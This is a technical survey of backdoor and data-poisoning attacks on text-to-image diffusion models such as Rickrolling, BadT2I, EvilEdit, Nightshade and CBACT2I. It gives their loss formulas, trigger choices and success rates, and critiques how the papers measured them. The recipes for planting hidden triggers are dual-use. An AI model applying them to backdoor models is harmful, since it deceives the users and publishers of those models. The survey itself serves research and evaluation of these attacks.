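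These are the success rates according to the classifier, with the length of training in what Vice and colleagues call epochs:

| System | Tokenizer | Text encoder | Denoiser | Epochs, encoder | Epochs, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.472 | 0.879 | 0.757 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Kandinsky | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.598 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.668 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

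This order applies only to the classifier, since the captioner ranked some of the attacks differently.

### Why the order changes between systems

Attacking the text encoder succeeds more often than attacking the denoiser on all three systems. The tokenizer attack ranks last on Stable Diffusion, first on DeepFloyd-IF and level with the encoder attack on Kandinsky. The 1.2-point gap on Kandinsky is too small to matter, since Vice and colleagues generated about 21,000 images in total, or roughly 2,000 per attack.

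The tokenizer attack has the same effect as typing the brand name into the prompt, so its success rate measures how well the unmodified model responds to that name. Vice and colleagues infer from the high rate on DeepFloyd-IF that its original training data already contained labelled pictures of these brands. That is very likely, and it explains why the attack succeeded so often on that model without any training by the attacker. DeepFloyd-IF also had the highest clean-model rate, meaning it drew the brands more often than the other models even when the prompt didn't ask for them.

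Stable Diffusion's denoiser must already have been able to draw something that the classifier recognised as the brand, because the encoder attack scored 0.879 without changing the denoiser. But Stable Diffusion didn't respond strongly to the brand's name in the middle of a long caption. Fine-tuning on pictures presumably produced vectors that evoke the brand more strongly than its name does. This is how the encoder attack could exceed the limit that applies to Rickrolling, which only imitates a typed prompt.

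The training pictures may also have helped by making the object more prominent. All of them showed the product and its logo clearly, whereas a COCO caption may mention a cup of coffee only as a detail on a crowded table. CLIP found either the plain object or the brand in 87% of Stable Diffusion's images when the tokenizer added the brand name, and in 95% after the encoder attack. The logo is probably also easier to recognise on a more prominent object.

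The unequal training lengths make it harder to compare the encoder with the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion, the denoiser was trained for 50 times as many epochs as the encoder and still did worse. The encoder may be the easier target, but 10,000 epochs may also have been too few or too many for the denoiser. "Epochs" may also mean single steps, since 10,000 full passes over 750 pictures, at four per step, would take almost 1.9 million steps on a single graphics card. In that case, the encoder saw each picture about once.

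The Kandinsky comparison is the cleanest because the encoder and the denoiser were both trained for 1,000 epochs at the same learning rate. Attacking the encoder gave a success rate nine percentage points higher. On DeepFloyd-IF, the stated learning rate for the encoder is 0.1 to 0.5, at least 5,000 times the rate for the denoiser. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by up to roughly the learning rate per step, so a rate that high would likely destroy the encoder. The figure is probably a misprint, so the learning rate behind the reported success rate of 0.714 is unknown.

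The encoder attack succeeded more often than the denoiser attack, but it usually reduced utility more. On Stable Diffusion, the encoder attack changed the utility score by 0.020 and the denoiser attack by 0.007. On DeepFloyd-IF, the changes were 0.041 and 0.008. The changes were about equal only on Kandinsky. A fairer test would train each part for several lengths of time and compare the success rates at the same loss of utility.

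The systems' designs could also matter. Like DALL-E 2, Kandinsky uses another network to turn the text vectors into a representation of an image before the denoiser uses them. A word like "burger" reaches the denoiser only indirectly, which may be why Kandinsky's denoiser attack had the lowest rate of the three. The table has only one trained model per cell and different settings in almost every row, so this effect can't be separated from the others.

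### Models with several text encoders

Newer systems combine several text encoders, so if an attacker changes only one, the others may still pass on the original prompt. *Tuning Just Enough* tests this on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a CLIP encoder with about 123 million weights, a larger one (CLIP-G) with 695 million, and the language model T5-XXL with almost 4.8 billion.

The researchers train each encoder separately with Rickrolling's two-part loss and a β of 0.9, then combine clean and backdoored encoders in all seven possible ways. The trigger is again a Cyrillic "o". The four kinds of target are a new prompt, a replaced object (a dog becomes a cat, bird, cup, banana or pair of sunglasses), an added style, and a changed action (such as "holding" instead of "pointing").

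The next table lists the smallest set of encoders that matches an attack on all three. The last two columns are for a cheaper version of the attack, MELT:

| Target | Encoders needed | Success, full training | Success, MELT | Weights trained by MELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
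| Action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

MELT keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a width of four, this means training 8,000 values instead of a million. Across all targets, the values MELT trains amount to between 0.1% and 0.2% of the three encoders' 5.6 billion weights. Its success rates are within about a percentage point of those from full training, and these differences have no meaning because most tests used only about 50 prompts per target.

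The number of encoders an attack must change seems to depend on how much of the original prompt it must suppress. When the attack replaced the whole prompt, changing both CLIP encoders gave a 70% success rate, and changing T5-XXL as well raised it to 98%. With a clean T5-XXL, the denoiser still received a full description of the original scene. An added style doesn't conflict with that description, which may be why changing the two CLIP encoders is enough to add one.

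The 100% success rate for replaced objects calls for more caution, because the classifier checked only for the new object, so a picture with both the dog and the cup would count as a success. Such pictures are quite likely, since only CLIP-G was backdoored and the other two encoders still encoded the dog in the prompt. Counting the pictures that still contain a dog would show how often the attack replaced it.

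Action targets had the lowest success rates, but the backdoor may not be the cause. *Tuning Just Enough* also uses CLIP to measure how well the pictures match the target prompt. For actions, the model scored 23.19 after the attack on all three encoders. The clean model scored 23.18, presumably on pictures made from the target prompt itself. If so, the backdoored model drew the actions as well as the clean model does when prompted for them directly, and most of the 24% of failures reflect the model's own difficulty with actions or the scorer's mistakes. The clean model's success rate on the target prompts themselves would settle this. The paper lists a clean-model rate of 0% on triggered prompts for every target, which is surprising for "touching", because a boy who points at a dog may well stand close enough to touch it.

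The same experiments also measured success rates for Rickrolling, which were not reported originally. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Rickrolling reached 98% for whole prompts, 99% for objects and 98% for styles. On SDXL, which has two CLIP encoders, its rate for whole prompts was 90.4%, compared with 94.2% for MELT. These rates are consistent with 47 and 49 successes out of 52 images, so MELT's lead may be only two images.

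Which encoder an attacker should target also depends on the system. In *TWIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) insert a backdoor by editing the text encoder's weights directly. According to *Tuning Just Enough*, they tested this on FLUX, which has two text encoders, and changing T5-XXL alone could replace a dog with a cat. On Stable Diffusion 3, changing CLIP-G alone was enough for a similar replacement.

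*Tuning Just Enough* concludes that the attacks hardly affect utility, but one of its two measures looks faulty. Its score for how well pictures match ordinary prompts is about 15 for every model, including the clean one. In *Rickrolling*'s tests, CLIP gave about the same score to pictures unrelated to the text. The pictures and prompts may have been paired wrongly, or the score may use another scale. The other measure, FID, rose from 24.5 to at most 26.0, but it doesn't measure whether a picture follows its prompt. So a backdoored encoder could misread some ordinary prompts without these tests revealing it.

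### How the backdoor changes prompts without the trigger

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) looked for this problem using Rickrolling's attribute variant on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with "black and white photo" as the target. The attack damaged ordinary requests for that target, so some users who asked for a black and white photo without any trigger got a colour picture.

They measure the change in a prompt's meaning with a semantic drift score:

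```
SDS(x) = 1 − cos( E(x), E*(x) )
```

Here x is a prompt without the trigger, E is the clean encoder, and E* is the backdoored one. A drift of zero means that the two encoders' vectors for the prompt point in the same direction. Rickrolling's clean similarity is one minus the drift, so its average of 0.98 corresponds to a drift of 0.02.

Chen and Zhu compared two groups of 120 prompts, both built from the same 20 subjects, such as a cat or a bridge. The first group combined the subjects with six expressions close to the target, such as "grayscale photo", and the second with neutral words like "studio photo". For the black and white target, the average drift was 9.43 times as large in the first group as in the second. For a target of blurry photos, the ratio was 3.17. For a dog, which is an object target, they used prompts about puppies and dog breeds, and the ratio was only 1.50.

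The drift also affected the pictures. A clean CLIP model scored how well pictures from the clean and backdoored generators matched their prompts, using the same random seeds for both. For black and white prompts, the score fell by up to 0.10 from a typical level of 0.30, while for neutral prompts it barely changed. The average difference between the groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). Nightshade, an attack that poisons training data, produced a similar pattern for prompts about its target.

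For the dog, there was no significant difference (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still describe severe failures among the worst-affected prompts, but their figures hardly support this. Among the worst 5%, which is only six of the 120 prompts in each group, the match fell by at least 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. Among the worst 1%, unrelated prompts did slightly worse than dog prompts.

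Their explanation starts from the two competing losses. The backdoor loss pulls triggered prompts towards the target's vectors, while the utility loss holds ordinary prompts in place, so the distortion concentrates around the target. To test this, they write the shift of a prompt as Δ(x) = E*(x) − E(x) and ask how quickly it changes between a prompt x_0 and close variants x_i:

```
g(x_0) = average of ‖Δ(x_i) − Δ(x_0)‖ / ‖E(x_i) − E(x_0)‖
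```

For example, a variant might replace "grayscale photo" with "monochrome photo". A large g means that a small change in wording changes the shift a lot. Values of g were higher for black and white prompts than for neutral ones. The shifts also varied mostly along a few common directions, so related prompts tended to move together. That could explain why a style is affected more than an object, since the same few directions may encode "black and white" for every subject.

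The usual utility tests can easily miss such damage. If one caption in a hundred asks for a black and white photo, and the score for how well the picture matches it falls by 0.10, the average over all captions falls by only 0.001. FID on COCO captions has the same weakness, so Rickrolling's good utility results are compatible with this drift.

The ninefold difference may not come entirely from the backdoor, because any fine-tuning might disturb prompts about unusual styles more than prompts for a plain photo. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder for reference but tested it only on general prompts. Testing it on black and white prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor. The contrast between style and object targets makes it less likely that fine-tuning alone explains the difference, but it doesn't show how much the backdoor contributes.

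The damage also depends on how the attacker changes the model's text processing. Chen and Zhu tested an attack that trains only the vector of one placeholder word and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Black and white prompts then matched their pictures about as well as before, with rare exceptions. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (2025) also edits single word vectors, though to correct a model's biases, and alters only 768 values in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4,864 in FLUX. Prompts without the edited word give the encoder the same input as before, so the edit can't change how they are encoded. An attacker who uses a rare word as the trigger could therefore avoid most of the collateral damage that Rickrolling causes.

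## Text triggers learned by the denoiser

Rickrolling and similar attacks change the text encoder, and the clean denoiser generates whatever the altered vectors describe. An attacker can instead leave the encoder unchanged and train the denoiser to respond to a trigger word. This kind of attack can produce things that no prompt describes, such as a particular logo in the corner or a stored photograph. But the denoiser receives only the encoder's vectors, not the prompt, so it can only respond to a trigger that clearly changes those vectors.

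### BadT2I: a patch, an object or a style

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, introduced BadT2I, which has three versions. The attacker controls the training, either as a contractor who trains the model for the victim or as the publisher of a finished checkpoint. The experiments fine-tune the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character that the tokenizer nevertheless registers. All three versions minimise a loss of the same form:

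```
L = λ·‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y with trigger)) − A‖²
    + (1 − λ)·‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − ε_clean(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²
```

The second line protects utility. On captions without the trigger, the denoiser should return the same answer as ε_clean, a frozen copy of the original. The weight λ is 0.5. The first line contains the backdoor, and A is the answer that the attacker wants for a triggered caption:

- For a patch, the training picture has the patch pasted into it, and A is the true noise.
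- For a replaced object, the training picture shows a cat. The attacker changes "cat" to "dog" in its caption and adds the trigger. A is what the clean denoiser returns for the original cat caption.
- For a style, the training picture is an ordinary one. A is what the clean denoiser returns when the caption also contains the style, such as "black and white photo".

In the last two versions, the clean denoiser acts as a teacher. It can already draw cats and black and white photos, so the attacker only has to link that ability to the trigger. The object version therefore needs few pictures, 250 of each of the two kinds.

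Zhai and colleagues trained the patch version for 2,000 steps and the other two for 8,000, with 16 examples per step. They report these results:

| Kind of target | Target | Success rate | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Landscape photograph | 97.8% | +0.03 |
| Patch | Smiling face drawn in lines | 88.5% | +0.33 |
| Patch | The letter M | 98.8% | +0.47 |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | −0.22 |
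| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | −0.02 |
| Style | Black and white photo | 75.7% | +0.19 |
| Style | Watercolour painting | 60.1% | +0.28 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% | +0.16 |

The clean model's FID is 12.97, so none of these changes matters. The test prompts are COCO captions. For prompts with the trigger, Zhai and colleagues report using 1,000 captions to measure pixel error but give no number for the success rates. Those rates are all whole tenths of a percent, which is consistent with 1,000 captions. If 1,000 were used, chance could move a rate of 70% by about three percentage points either way.

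Classifiers trained for the purpose scored the attacks. The ones for patches and styles were right on more than 95% of their test pictures, and the one for objects on more than 90%. Classifier errors can't explain why a quarter to two fifths of the object and style attacks failed. If the object classifier recognises 90% of real cats and mistakes 10% of dogs for cats, correcting for these errors raises the success rates from 65.8% to about 70% and from 73.0% to about 79%. For the styles, the corrected rates are between 61% and 79%.

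The style classifier was trained on pictures from the clean Stable Diffusion model, half of them made with the style named in the prompt. It could tell the two halves apart more than 95% of the time, so the clean model must nearly always have produced the style when the prompt named it. The trigger is therefore much weaker than adding "watercolor painting" to the prompt.

Patches have an advantage over objects and styles because they always look the same and sit in the same 128×128 pixels at the upper left, so a late sampling step can still correct an early failure. A dog is harder to turn into a cat once its outline has emerged from the noise. Zhai and colleagues found that the patch backdoor levelled off after 2,000 training steps, while the object and style backdoors needed 8,000. They conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than meaning. The difference may also reflect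 how the backdoors were trained, because the patch backdoor is trained on real noise, while the other two are trained to imitate another network.

When the prompt contained "puppy", a word missing from the training captions, the backdoored model drew a kitten, so the object backdoor does more than swap one word for another. This makes the attack harder to avoid by rephrasing, though the evidence is a sample picture rather than a measured success rate.

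One denoiser can hold all three kinds of backdoor. Zhai and colleagues trained one with a separate trigger for each, and the success rates were 98.1% for the landscape patch, 61.8% for the cat and 72.9% for black and white. This run had 8,000 steps, like the separate runs for objects and styles, but twice as many examples per step. The cat backdoor therefore got nearly as many examples as in its own run, about 115,000 instead of 128,000. Success rates were only slightly lower than in the separate runs, which suggests that the backdoors interfered little with each other.

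Ordinary words were a less reliable trigger. With plain poisoning and the phrase "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of those words. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by adding captions to the utility term that had only part of the phrase, or had all of it in the wrong position. The patch then appeared only when the prompt began with the whole phrase. Success rates don't measure this fault because they are calculated only on prompts with the complete trigger.

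### VillanDiffusion with a caption as trigger

Chou and colleagues also built a version of VillanDiffusion for text prompts. It keeps the text encoder frozen and trains a small adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser. The target is one fixed picture, either a cat or a hacker:

```
L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, τ(y))‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(g_t, t, τ(y with trigger))‖²
```

Here x_t is the noisy version of the caption's own picture and g_t is the noisy version of the target. The two terms have equal weight for every caption in the training set, so each caption appears both with and without the trigger. By the paper's definition, this is a poison rate of 100%.

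The experiments used two small, specialised datasets, 833 captioned pictures of Pokémon and the faces of CelebA-HQ-Dialog. Training lasted 50,000 steps with one example each. Chou and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, and the printed rates for Pokémon fit 249 images, or 83 captions in three runs. An image counts as a success if its pixel error falls below a cut-off. The table shows six of the ten triggers. In each cell, the first number is the success rate with the trigger and the second is the rate for the same model on captions without it:

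| Trigger | Pokémon, cat | Pokémon, hacker | Faces, cat | Faces, hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mignneko | 100% / 13% | 100% / 16% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 1% |
| latte coffee | 99% / 11% | 100% / 4% | 64% / 4% | 100% / 2% |
| fedora | 96% / 14% | 100% / 12% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 1% |
| cat | 70% / 13% | 90% / 65% | 53% / 5% | 100% / 1% |
| sks | 28% / 17% | 89% / 76% | 100% / 5% | 100% / 0% |
| anonymous | 23% / 18% | 88% / 78% | 4% / 6% | 81% / 2% |

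The rate on ordinary captions is essential for interpreting the success rate. With "anonymous" as the trigger and the hacker as the target, the Pokémon model succeeds 88% of the time, but it also passes the test on 78% of ordinary captions. Its FID has risen from 50 to 184, and it has largely stopped generating Pokémon. On the same task, "latte coffee" succeeds 100% of the time, with a rate of 4% on ordinary captions and an FID of 57.

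Chou and colleagues attribute the differences to caption similarity, the cosine between the encoder's vectors for a caption with and without the trigger. If a trigger barely changes the vectors, a denoiser behind a frozen encoder can't distinguish the two captions, so it will generate the target for both or for neither. The results on Pokémon fit this well, since the weak triggers there have similar target rates whether or not they are in the caption.

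On the faces, however, similarity can't be the whole explanation. A caption with "anonymous" is equally similar to the same caption without it whichever picture the attacker chose, yet the trigger scored 4% for the cat and 81% for the hacker. "Latte coffee" scored 64% for the cat and 100% for the hacker. The denoiser could evidently detect these triggers, so something else must have gone wrong with the cat, perhaps an unlucky training run. An attack that tends either to work well or to fail would produce such differences.

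The tables also contain a row that seems to describe a model without a backdoor, but it is probably a copying mistake. The row has the same errors for the cat as for the hacker, and a set of images is unlikely to be equally far from two different pictures. The rates for captions without the trigger are therefore a better baseline than this row, whose 72% success rate on the faces is higher than the 64% for "latte coffee".

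### A handful of images

Personalisation methods teach a generator to draw one particular thing, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned two of these methods into attacks by supplying photographs that don't match the caption. The caption might read "[V] car", where "[V]" is a made-up word, while the four to six photographs show a particular dog. The attacker still publishes the resulting model, but needs very little data and one graphics card.

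Both methods use the ordinary diffusion loss and differ in what they allow to change:

```
Textual inversion:  min over v   E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y with v))‖² ]
DreamBooth:         min over θ   E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]
```

Textual inversion adds a new entry to the tokenizer's vocabulary and trains only its vector, v. Because the denoiser stays frozen, a backdoor made this way is an attack on the text input, and v can only produce what the denoiser can already draw. DreamBooth leaves the vocabulary unchanged and trains the denoiser's weights, θ.

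Huang and colleagues generated 100 images for each pairing of trigger and target, always with the same sentence, "A photo of a [V] car" or "A photo of a [V] fridge". CLIP then decided whether each image was closer to the class in the trigger or to the class of the target:

| Method and trigger | Backpack | Can | Clock | Bowl | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, "[V] car" | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
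| Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 85% | 99% | 74% | 44% | 77% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 89% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

DreamBooth has to use words that already have a meaning. Huang and colleagues argue that the old meaning of "car" competes with the new one, so the model sometimes draws the target and sometimes a car. This explains the difference between the two methods, but not why "[V] fridge" averaged 97% and "[V] car" 76%, unless the old meaning of "car" is harder to displace than that of "fridge".

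Huang and colleagues' main claim for the attack is that it is "tailored", meaning that it produces a specific object. They consider this more harmful than producing a general class when the object is, say, a particular politician. The 100% success rate doesn't test this claim, because CLIP was used only to classify each image as a car or a dog, and any dog counted. The evidence that the attack produces the individual dog consists of sample pictures.

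A more serious problem with the DreamBooth rates is that the attacks also damaged the model's output on prompts without the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested prompts such as "a photo of backpack" and used CLIP to check the images. The clean model drew the right object at least 94% of the time. After the DreamBooth attacks, the average was 9% for backpacks, 21% for cars, 43% for dogs and 6% for fridges. Any user would notice at once that the model usually fails to draw what they ask for, so it has no working backdoor. The high success rates may partly reflect a general tendency to draw the target, even without the trigger. Huang and colleagues advise against this version.

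After textual inversion, the same test gave averages of 99% to 100%, as expected, since only the new token's vector has changed. The new token can consist of ordinary words. When the tokenizer treats "beautiful car" as a single entry, that phrase produces a dog, while "beautiful" and "car" on their own keep their meaning. However, the victim has to load the attacker's vocabulary file along with the model, and a suspicious user could check that file for added entries.

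Few images does not mean a low poison rate. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues always used six images and varied how many showed the dog. The others showed what the caption described:

| Dogs among six images | Textual inversion, "[V] car" | Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
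| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The attack almost never worked when a third of the images were wrong. Textual inversion adjusts only one vector to fit all six images, so the majority probably determines what that vector represents. An attacker who adds one wrong image to someone else's personalisation set would therefore achieve nothing under these conditions.

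### EvilEdit: changing the weights by formula

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did without training altogether. Their attack, EvilEdit, rewrites the matrices W_K and W_V, which turn text vectors into the keys and values of cross-attention. The aim is that the trigger gives the same keys and values as the target. In the simplest case, with one vector c for the trigger and one vector g for the target, the new matrix W* minimises

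```
‖W*·c − W·g‖² + λ·‖W* − W‖²
```

The first term makes the trigger act like the target, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. Since both terms are squares, the minimum has an exact solution:

```
W* = W + W·(g − c)·cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)
```

The computer evaluates this once for each matrix, so the attack needs no images and, according to the paper's full title, takes one second.

The formula also gives the edit's side effects on other words. The output for a word with vector v shifts by W·(g − c) multiplied by (c·v)/(λ + ‖c‖²), so it doesn't change if v is at right angles to c. If λ is a tenth of ‖c‖², the trigger's output moves 91% of the way to the target's, and the output for a word with c·v equal to half of ‖c‖² shifts in the same direction by 45% of that full distance. A smaller λ strengthens the backdoor but also increases the damage to related words, unless the attacker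 adds terms that preserve those words' outputs.

The attack also sometimes fails because the text encoder adjusts each vector to its context. The trigger's vector in "a photo of" differs slightly from its vector at the end of a long caption, and the edit fits only the vectors the attacker used to calculate it. An attacker who tests with short prompts of the same form could easily measure a higher success rate than users would see.

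In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, so the attacker can calculate the edit to each layer separately. The denoisers in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are transformers that update the text vectors along with the image at each layer. After the first layer, the trigger's vector depends on the noise and the partly generated image. A fixed formula for the edits should therefore fit less well, so success rates from older models may not carry over to these.

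### Attackers who can only supply data

An attacker who only plants misleading pictures and captions can't choose which part of the generator learns the false association. The denoiser will learn it if the victim trains only that part, but both the denoiser and the encoder may learn it if the victim trains both.

Pan and colleagues tested the method that later papers call BiBadDiff. It copies the classic attack on classifiers, in which the attacker stamps a small patch on pictures of various things and labels them all as the target class. A generator receives the label and produces a picture, so an ordinary request for the target class can give a picture of something else, a correct picture with the patch on it, or a normal picture. Each outcome needs its own rate, because a single figure that counts every patch as a success would combine pictures of the wrong object with correct pictures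 that have a small blemish.

In *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses a common concept, such as dogs, and supplies examples that teach the model to draw cats instead. There is no secret trigger, so the attack affects everyone who later asks for a dog.

A success rate means something different for Nightshade than for a backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor's success on triggered prompts and the model's utility on all the others, and a good attack scores well on both. For Nightshade, the prompts about dogs are the triggered prompts, so a success rate of 80% also means that the model fails at 80% of the requests for dogs. The clean-model rate is the share of dog prompts that the original model already gets wrong. The attack can't be stealthy in the usual sense, and doesn't need to be if its purpose is to discourage training on the pictures.

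The poison rate should also be calculated as a share of the examples of the targeted concept, rather than of the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures, a thousand of which show dogs, and an attacker adds a hundred false dog pictures. These make up about 0.01% of the dataset but about 9% of the dog pictures. The 9% should be compared with the 5% or 10% in experiments with starting noise, where every poisoned example teaches the same trigger.

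Chen and Zhu tested Nightshade with 100 mislabelled pet photographs. They measured semantic drift, not how many pictures came out wrong, so their results can't be converted into a success rate. The drift was largest for prompts with the poisoned word "dog", smaller for prompts about cats and smallest for unrelated prompts.

A weakness of mislabelled pairs is that a person or a captioning model can notice that the picture doesn't match its text. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) makes this criticism of most existing attacks and proposes one in which the captions stay correct. For an attacker who relies on someone else to collect the training data, getting poisoned pairs past such checks matters at least as much as the success rate after training.

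### Two altered parts that work only together

Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, aimed at users who assemble a generator from parts, for example an encoder that understands anime terms and a denoiser with a certain style. Their attack, CBACT2I, splits the backdoor between the two. The altered encoder answers the trigger with a secret signal, and the altered denoiser reacts to that signal:

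```
L_encoder  = α·‖E*(y with trigger) − e_s‖² + (1 − α)·‖E*(y) − E(y)‖²
L_denoiser = β·‖ε_θ(g_t, t, e_s) − ε‖²
             + (1 − β)·‖ε_θ(z_t, t, E(y)) − ε_clean(z_t, t, E(y))‖²
```

E and E* are the clean and altered encoders, and g_t is the noisy version of a target picture. The signal, e_s, is the clean encoder's vectors for the caption, with every value in the first vector set to 2. The attacker trains each part separately on 256 captioned pictures for 200 epochs, with α and β both set to 0.5. The trigger is a Cyrillic "a" or the word "McDonald".

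In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The first vector belongs to a marker that opens every prompt, so a trigger later in the prompt couldn't affect it. "First vector" therefore presumably means the vector of the first word, which would require the trigger to come first. If so, the published rates apply to triggers at the beginning of a prompt.

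Jiang and colleagues tested two targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a fixed cartoon and the style of Van Gogh. For the cartoon they report SSIM, and for the style the share of images that a purpose-trained classifier accepts. The ranges cover both triggers:

| Text encoder | Denoiser | Fixed cartoon (SSIM) | Van Gogh style (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Altered | 0.11 | Not reported |
| Altered | Clean | Not reported | Not reported |
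| Altered | Altered | 0.944 to 0.948 | 93.9% to 94.2% |

The low value for the clean encoder is expected, because that encoder never produces the signal. In the other mixed pairing, a clean denoiser receives a vector of twos, an input it was never trained on, which might spoil the picture and reveal the attack. Jiang and colleagues claim that nothing happens, and they support this with sample pictures. The FID for this pairing, 17.44 compared with 17.12 for the clean model, comes from prompts without the trigger, so it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

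The attack that altered both the encoder and the denoiser didn't depend on one particular model. Jiang and colleagues combined three encoders with three denoisers, including the anime model Waifu Diffusion, and the SSIM for the cartoon stayed between 0.927 and 0.959 in all nine pairings.

They also tried targets closer to real abuse, using GPT-4o to judge 100 images for each. The word "doctor" produced a white doctor in 97% of images, "dog" produced a bloody scene in 98%, and "electric car" produced a car with a Tesla logo in 94%. The doctor result is the hardest to interpret without the clean model's rate, because image generators draw many white doctors anyway. If the clean model did so 60% of the time, the backdoor would have added only 37 percentage points. The clean model's rate for bloody dog scenes must be close to zero.

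All these rates assume that the user has installed both altered parts. Among people who download the encoder, if one in twenty also picks the matching denoiser, the trigger would work for fewer than 5%. Jiang and colleagues accept this because they care more about controlling who is affected than about reaching many users. BadT2I's losses train the denoiser against a given encoder, and Jiang and colleagues' table of training times lists it among the attacks on the denoiser alone. This contradicts their claim that earlier attacks such as BadT2I must train the encoder and the denoiser together, which would rule them out for assembled models.

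### Original rates by level of control

The attacks with published rates of their own compare as follows:

| What the attacker controls | Attack | Target | Scorer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of encoder and denoiser | CBACT2I | Style | Purpose-trained classifier | 94% |
| Training of encoder and denoiser | CBACT2I | Bias, gore, logo | GPT-4o | 94% to 98% |
| Training of the denoiser | BadT2I | Patch | Purpose-trained classifier | 89% to 99% |
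| Training of the denoiser | BadT2I | Object | Purpose-trained classifier | 66% to 73% |
| Training of the denoiser | BadT2I | Style | Purpose-trained classifier | 60% to 76% |
| Training of the denoiser | VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | Error cut-off | 4% to 100% |
| Short fine-tuning, 4 to 6 images | DreamBooth | Object | CLIP, two options | 44% to 100% |
| One new vector, 4 to 6 images | Textual inversion | Object | CLIP, two options | 99% to 100% |

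Training a single vector on a few pictures appears to have a higher success rate than retraining the whole denoiser, even though it gives the attacker less control. Huang and colleagues compare 99.3% for textual inversion with 69.4% for BadT2I and conclude that their attack is much more effective. The 69.4% is the average of BadT2I's two object rates, 65.8% and 73.0%.

The two tests have little in common, however. BadT2I had to turn dogs into cats in images generated from varied COCO captions, where the dog might be small or half hidden, and its classifier had an error rate of up to 10%. Textual inversion had to put one object into one short sentence, which was the same for all 100 images. A rate of 99% would probably not hold for captions with several people, objects and actions.

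The two style results are more comparable, since both papers trained a ResNet18 on pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made with and without the style. Jiang and colleagues reached 94%, while Zhai and colleagues reached at most 76%. The difference more likely comes from the training method or the styles themselves than from control of the encoder. A vector full of twos is much easier to detect than an invisible space, but BadT2I's denoiser detected the same space easily enough to produce a patch in as many as 98.8% of images. Van Gogh's swirls may be easier to learn than watercolour, and easier for a classifier to spot.

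An attacker's control over training affects which goals are possible more clearly than it affects the success rate. Textual inversion can't reproduce a photograph that the denoiser has never learned, and an attacker who only supplies data can't add a utility term to the training loss to hide the damage. Testing whether control also affects the success rate would require running these attacks on the same captions with the same scorer.

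## Nine attacks run under the same conditions

Lin and colleagues ran nine published attacks under shared conditions in their benchmark, BackdoorDM. None of the attacks was their own, so they had no reason to tune one more carefully than the others. They released the first version of the paper in February 2025, revised it in July and published it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The scores below come from the first version, so the NeurIPS tables may differ in places. However, a description of the benchmark's released models, copied on the third-party site AlphaNeural, lists the same scores.

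Most of the text attacks use Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the victim model, with each attack's default settings and one target for each type of backdoor. GPT-4o scores the images to produce the success rate, the preservation rate and an accuracy score. The accuracy score measures how well the backdoored model follows prompts without the trigger.

GPT-4o's success rates all have at most one decimal place, while many of the other scores have two. This is consistent with testing each attack on 1,000 pictures. If so, chance could move a rate near 50% by about three percentage points either way, and a rate near 97% by about one.

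### Turning a dog into a cat

Five attacks had the same task, which was to draw a cat when a prompt with the trigger asked for a dog. The image classifier in the third column is a ViT:

| Attack | Success, GPT-4o | Success, ViT | Preservation | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 84.3% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
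| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% | 83.9% |

Rickrolling has the highest success rate and by far the lowest preservation rate, and both follow from its design. The version in this test replaces the whole prompt with a request for a cat, so the denoiser only has to draw one common animal. The 5.5% preservation rate is probably coincidence, such as when the cat picture happens to include a sofa that was also in the prompt.

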